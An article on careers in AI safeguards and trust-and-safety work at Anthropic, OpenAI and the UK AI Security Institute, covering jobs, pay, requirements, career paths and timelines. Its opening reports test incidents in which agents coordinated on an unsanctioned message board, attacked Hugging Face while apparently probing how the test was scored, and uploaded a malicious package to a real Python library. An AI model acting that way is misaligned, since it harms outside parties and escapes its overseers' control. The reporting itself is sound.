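Misuse filters are designed to catch people with bad intentions, but no such person was behind the attack on Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents carried out during a cybersecurity test in July. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

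Anthropic's models did similar things. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a real public library of Python software (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). This was one of four break-ins that Anthropic disclosed between July and September. The company had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. At both companies, the people giving the instructions were running legitimate tests, so there would have been no reason for a filter that judged requests to block theirs.

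Some safeguards work may still help with misalignment. The safeguards software engineer's job includes catching unwanted model behaviour, but the monitoring listed in Anthropic's advertisement is for unwanted behaviour "from our API partners", the businesses that build on Claude, and most of the other duties concern abuse and users' reports. An applicant who wants to work on misalignment may want to ask how much of the job involves monitoring the model itself. The methods might also carry over to misalignment. A probe that reads a model's internal activity might be trained to recognise an agent breaking out of a test, but Cunningham and colleagues trained theirs to recognise harmful content about weapons.

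In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei also lists loss of control and misuse as separate risks. He concludes that investing in prevention isn't enough, and that companies must also improve their models more slowly so that prevention can keep up. If he is right, even an excellent safeguards team can address only part of the problem, and the rest depends on the people who decide how fast to build.

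### Four jobs compared

A good fraud and scams analyst at Anthropic improves the safeguards that make scams harder, but this does not lower the risk of catastrophe. Romance scams and phishing ruin their victims one at a time, and even very large total losses would not threaten humanity's survival. The work would lower that risk only if it produced a detection method that colleagues also used against weapons.

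The violence and extremism analyst's work is more relevant to catastrophic risk. A few violent extremists want to kill as many people as possible, and someone who reviews high-risk content might notice one of them asking about pathogens. Most cases will involve propaganda, threats or attacks with ordinary weapons, which are terrible but not catastrophic in the sense used here. An analyst who investigates suspicious accounts together with the biological-weapons specialists plausibly reduces catastrophic risk. This is much less plausible if those specialists handle all cases involving pathogens themselves.

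Of the four jobs, Anthropic's safety-evaluations analyst has the broadest claim to lowering the risk of catastrophe. If the tests before launch cover biological weapons, the analyst can help keep a dangerous model off the market. A test may also reveal misbehaviour that no user asked for, so this is the only one of the four jobs that could directly catch misalignment. But the analyst also helps prepare models for launch, and doing that well lets Anthropic sell them sooner. The case for the job looks strongest if a bad result can stop a release, but Anthropic does not promise this in the advertisement.

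The last job, Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Lead, Frontier Abuse Enforcement*, involves pursuing people who use Claude's answers to train competing models, a practice called distillation. Even if no one is planning an attack, another developer could gain powerful abilities cheaply and release them without safeguards, which would also shorten the delay that Anthropic's filters provide. How much enforcement helps depends on how much rivals rely on distillation, and Reuters found disagreement about that in November 2026. One unnamed US official said the US government saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

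The same work also protects Anthropic's business. The enforcement lead helps the legal team document violations of the company's intellectual property, and Anthropic prefers applicants with a background or interest in areas such as "competitive intelligence". A reader could rate this job above the other three if they think a longer lead over competitors lets Anthropic go more carefully, or could reasonably rate it last if they think that lead drives the race.

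## Can someone without machine-learning training enter AI safety this way?

People without machine-learning training can get many safeguards jobs, but few of those jobs suit beginners. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 32 openings for preventing misuse in July 2026, most paying in the mid to upper $200,000s. The jobs covered subjects from financial scams to nuclear weapons, and applicants needed real-world knowledge of the danger as well as technical ability.

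### What the jobs require and pay

Anthropic's safety-evaluations analyst role is one of the most accessible for a generalist. The company looks for experience in trust and safety, policy enforcement or similar work at a technology company. It doesn't ask for a machine-learning background, and it treats SQL, a language for querying databases, as a bonus.

Enforcement analysts usually need stronger data skills. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026) is a job for someone who tracks influence operations, election interference and surveillance. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) is harder to get without a technical background, because the analyst must already know how attackers work.

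Subject specialists sometimes need no trust-and-safety experience. Anthropic wants a chemist or chemical engineer with a doctorate for its *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* role. For its *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* role (2026), it requires applied expertise in weapons systems and prefers, but does not require, some understanding of machine learning. A biologist new to AI would have more trouble getting OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* job, because OpenAI also looks for extensive experience writing and enforcing policies for machine-learning models.

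OpenAI's operations jobs are closer to older trust-and-safety work. The *Global Safety Response Operations Analyst* handles urgent cases on rotating shifts, including nights and holidays. The *Senior Operations Analyst, User Safety & Risk Operations* takes on new or poorly understood problems and builds processes that others can run.

| Job | Experience | Data skills | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluations analyst, Anthropic | Trust and safety or similar | SQL a bonus | $230,000–270,000 |
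| Integrity analyst, Anthropic | Influence operations, elections, privacy or similar | SQL or similar required, Python preferred | $285,000–330,000 |
| Cyber harm analyst, Anthropic | Cybersecurity, plus content review or enforcement | SQL and/or Python required | $285,000–330,000 |
| Chemical weapons policy manager, Anthropic | PhD and 5–8+ years | None specified | $245,000–285,000 |
| Response analyst, OpenAI | 5+ years | None specified | $189,000–210,000 plus equity |
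| Senior operations analyst, OpenAI | 8+ years | Must be good with data, SQL a bonus | $252,000–335,000 plus equity |
| Model policy manager, OpenAI | Chemistry, biology or biosecurity | None specified | $207,000–295,000 plus equity |

Job titles are a poor guide to pay. Anthropic offered $230,000 to $270,000 for the enforcement lead on distillation, less than it offered for the cyber analyst.

Employers may also hire people who fall short of these requirements, and Anthropic tells applicants they need not meet every one. In a February 2026 advertisement, it asked for only two years' experience in fraud detection, trust and safety or a similar field, but it also wanted strong SQL and Python. Someone can learn basic SQL in a few months of evenings, but gaining the casework experience takes years.

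### Where beginners start

Dave Willner, OpenAI's first head of trust and safety, began at Facebook in 2008 by helping users reset their passwords, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Dave Willner*. He joined Facebook's first team of moderators, wrote the company's first systematic content policies and later built a policy team at Airbnb. He started working with OpenAI after leaving Airbnb in 2021.

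Willner moved from support to moderation inside one young company. That is probably harder now, because AI companies give at least some of their reviewing to contractors. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Lead, User Well-Being* trains "review partners" and checks their work, and OpenAI's *Trust & Safety Operations Analyst* supports vendor teams. A beginner might find work with one of these contractors, or at a social network or marketplace, and apply to an AI company later. Contractors' staff learn to apply rules consistently, but they may never meet the engineers who build the filters.

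The TSPA's job board is an obvious place to look. In a guide for Harvard FAS career services, Theodora Skeadas, who writes trust-and-safety policy at the delivery company DoorDash, also recommends the job boards run by 80,000 Hours and the non-profit All Tech Is Human. The guide lists mentoring too, including the TSPA's coffee hours. Skeadas spent six years at a consultancy analysing social media for the US government, then two at Twitter, and became an independent consultant after Twitter's 2022 layoffs. Alongside the DoorDash job, Skeadas now leads red teaming part-time at Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that tests the social effects of AI models. So people can get experience testing AI without first joining a frontier company.

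Trust-and-safety experience may also hurt foreigners' chances of getting a US work visa. In a December 2025 cable, the State Department told consular officers to "thoroughly explore" visa applicants' work histories for content moderation, fact-checking, compliance and trust and safety, according to Michigan Public (2025). NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump’s Visa Ban on Content Moderators Aids America’s Adversaries* (2025) describes the cable as an instruction to start rejecting people who had done such work when they apply for an H-1B, the usual visa for skilled workers.

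Willner expected the new H-1B scrutiny to have little effect on social media companies. He said in News India Times' *Tech workers face new H1-B scrutiny as Trump targets ‘censorship’* that they often don't sponsor moderators, because visas are expensive and complicated and the jobs are lower-paid and less prestigious. For an individual, though, a platform job taken as a first step could count against a later visa application, so anyone considering one should check the current rules before accepting. Some of the work is also available outside the United States, such as OpenAI's *User Safety & Risk Operations Analyst, Global Response* post in Dublin.

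### Skills, access and credentials

80,000 Hours thinks career capital can matter more than direct impact at the start of a career, because junior staff usually have less direct impact and more time to use what they learn. A safeguards job can provide skills, access and credentials, and later employers value them differently.

The most transferable skills are threat modelling (working out who might cause a harm and how), designing evaluations, responding to incidents and drafting policy. Anthropic's conventional-weapons manager job requires all four. Anthropic also prefers applicants for that job who have worked in trust and safety and can weigh precision against recall for rare, dangerous cases. A fraud analyst makes the same kind of trade-off when tuning a scam classifier, but would still lack the required knowledge of weapons.

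The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, also advertised for a *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards* and counted trust-and-safety tooling and content moderation as relevant experience, alongside applied machine learning. The job would probably suit someone who built moderation tools better than someone who wrote the rules.

Access means contact with decision-makers and the systems they make decisions about. It is most valuable to someone who wants to transfer to an alignment or preparedness team in the same company, since the managers there can see their work. Someone who later becomes an independent researcher or writer can also use what they learned about how the company makes decisions. How much access a job gives depends on the team. OpenAI's *Trust & Safety Operations Analyst, Ads* is in a group meant to help OpenAI expand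 advertising safely, and someone there might rarely meet a person who works on biological weapons risks.

Credentials matter most to employers who find an unfamiliar background hard to judge. They may matter less at the AI Security Institute, which for one adviser post is "not looking for a particular CV" and cares more about qualities such as taking ownership and working well with others. Having worked at a well-known company can even count against an applicant. 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators may worry about a former employee's loyalties, especially if that person still owns shares.

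### People who made the move

Andrea Vallone's career is the best evidence that someone can move from platform policy to alignment. Vallone has a degree in English and psychology, and worked in public affairs at Edelman before managing product policy on Facebook's integrity side, according to The Org's *Andrea V*. She then spent three years at OpenAI, where she founded the Model Policy research team, led work on how models should respond to users in emotional distress, and worked on GPT-4, GPT-5 and the company's reasoning models. She joined Anthropic's alignment team in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. An enforcement analyst who reviews accounts would have to change jobs to gain that experience of shaping models.

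Steven Adler's work in product safety also led to work on catastrophic risk, but he has a master's degree in computer science, according to Roots of Progress' *Steven Adler*, so he is weaker evidence for someone without technical training. The Org's *Steven Adler* describes a path from management consulting to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and then to OpenAI, where he led work on technology to prevent misuse. He later led the company's evaluations of dangerous capabilities. He left after four years, and in January 2025 he called the race to build artificial general intelligence "a very risky gamble", Fortune (2025) reports. He now researches and writes independently about avoiding AI catastrophes.

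Rosie Campbell was assistant director of an AI safety research group at Berkeley before she joined OpenAI, so her job there on the responsible use of language models was not how she entered the field. Foresight Institute's *Rosie Campbell*, from 2022, describes her leading the team that did this work. She later did policy research at OpenAI on issues including dangerous-capability evaluations, and now runs Eleos AI Research, a non-profit that studies whether AI systems could matter morally.

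Andrew Strait moved from content moderation to AI governance. He developed and applied Google's moderation policies on hate speech, terrorist content and child safety, then worked on ethics and policy at Google DeepMind, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Andrew Strait*. He later became an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation in Britain. His career is a good precedent for someone interested in governance, though much of that field has little to do with extinction risk.

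The careers of all four people are publicly documented because they went fairly well. Analysts who applied to alignment teams and were not hired leave no such record, so these cases cannot be used to estimate a success rate.

Another group had a harder time. In interviews about entering AI safety, 13 professionals with an average of 15 years' experience called it the most complicated career change they had attempted. Their backgrounds included technology, policy, law and operations. One senior person went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven eventually felt unable to keep investing in the change. Most of the 13 had come forward after an earlier article on the subject, which may have attracted people with complaints.

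Those interviews were mainly about AI safety organisations in general, so they are more relevant to the step after a safeguards job than to getting one. One employer reported receiving 670 applications for a single post, and three reported trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. Five people involved in hiring described screening questions that measured familiarity with the AI safety community more than professional competence. A few years at Anthropic or OpenAI might therefore help an outsider more than an equally demanding job at a bank, simply because the person reading the application would recognise the experience.

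### What the work can cost

Some of this work is distressing. Anthropic tells applicants for the user well-being post to expect regular exposure to sexual material involving children, and offers support to staff who do this work. Alice Hunsberger, who has worked in trust and safety at OpenAI and the dating app Grindr, told Navaroli for *Through to Thriving* (2025) that nobody can do such work without being affected by it. She called it rewarding as well as "heartbreaking and traumatizing".

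Trust-and-safety staff may also have little bargaining power. In the same discussion, Jerrel Peterson, Spotify's director of content policy, said that many strong professionals in the field were out of work or worried about losing their jobs. That makes it riskier for an analyst to object to a launch or refuse a bad assignment. Chemical-weapons specialists are presumably harder to replace.

High pay can keep people in a job they have come to doubt. 80,000 Hours notes that AI companies often reward people for staying, at least for the first few years, and that some employees leave later than they think they should. Moving into government can mean a very large pay cut. The AI Security Institute's *Strategy Associate* role pays £47,355 to £52,090, though it is probably more junior than most of the company jobs above. Someone who plans to move on could make leaving easier by living on roughly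 what the later job would pay.

Some of the people 80,000 Hours consulted warned that social pressure from colleagues may lead staff to take AI risk less seriously, even if they hear no good argument for doing so. Staff may find it hard to tell whether an argument or the pressure changed their minds. 80,000 Hours thinks staff at the leading companies are unlikely to reverse their views completely, since those companies take some of the risks seriously.

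Mrinank Sharma wrote about such pressure when he resigned from Anthropic on 9 February 2026. He had joined in August 2023 and led the Safeguards Research Team. His research included work on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and on models' tendency to flatter users. He did not run the teams that review accounts and enforce rules. In his letter he wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in wider society and at Anthropic, "where we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most".

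The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure* connects this to the company's growing commercial ambitions. That reading is plausible, but the passage doesn't mention any decision that Sharma opposed. His warning that "the world is in peril" also went beyond AI. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* quotes him applying it to "a whole series of interconnected crises". His resignation is evidence that a senior safeguards researcher felt these pressures, but it is much weaker evidence of whether Anthropic's safeguards work.

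### How much time is left

Someone who starts two years of preparation in January 2027 will finish in January 2029. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If that is right, the preparation would end at least a year after such systems arrive, too late to help with their arrival. There might still be useful work to do in 2029, but companies and governments could already have made many of the important decisions.

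Other forecasters think there is much more time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve explosively and surpass every human expert before 2029. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when AI would beat highly skilled professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Their median answer was 2050, assuming it happens this century. These milestones are broader than replacing AI researchers, which explains part of the gap in dates. Even so, if the crucial period is in the 2040s, two years of preparation would use only a small part of the time available.

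The forecasts matter most to beginners. An experienced fraud investigator could apply now for the job Anthropic advertised in February, which asked for two years' experience, or for OpenAI's response analyst job, which asks for five. Someone who takes a first platform job in January 2027 would meet those requirements in 2029 and 2032.

AI tools may shorten the technical preparation. OpenAI expects its senior operations analysts to build prototypes without waiting for a technical team, and Anthropic wants its safety-evaluations analyst to use tools such as Claude Code. But the same tools could let a smaller team handle more cases, which would leave fewer jobs.

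Someone who expects the crucial period to begin in 2027 or 2028 has little reason to take an advertising-safety job just to make a later move. A job testing models for dangerous abilities would be a better choice, because the work could be useful from the first few months even if the person never moved on.
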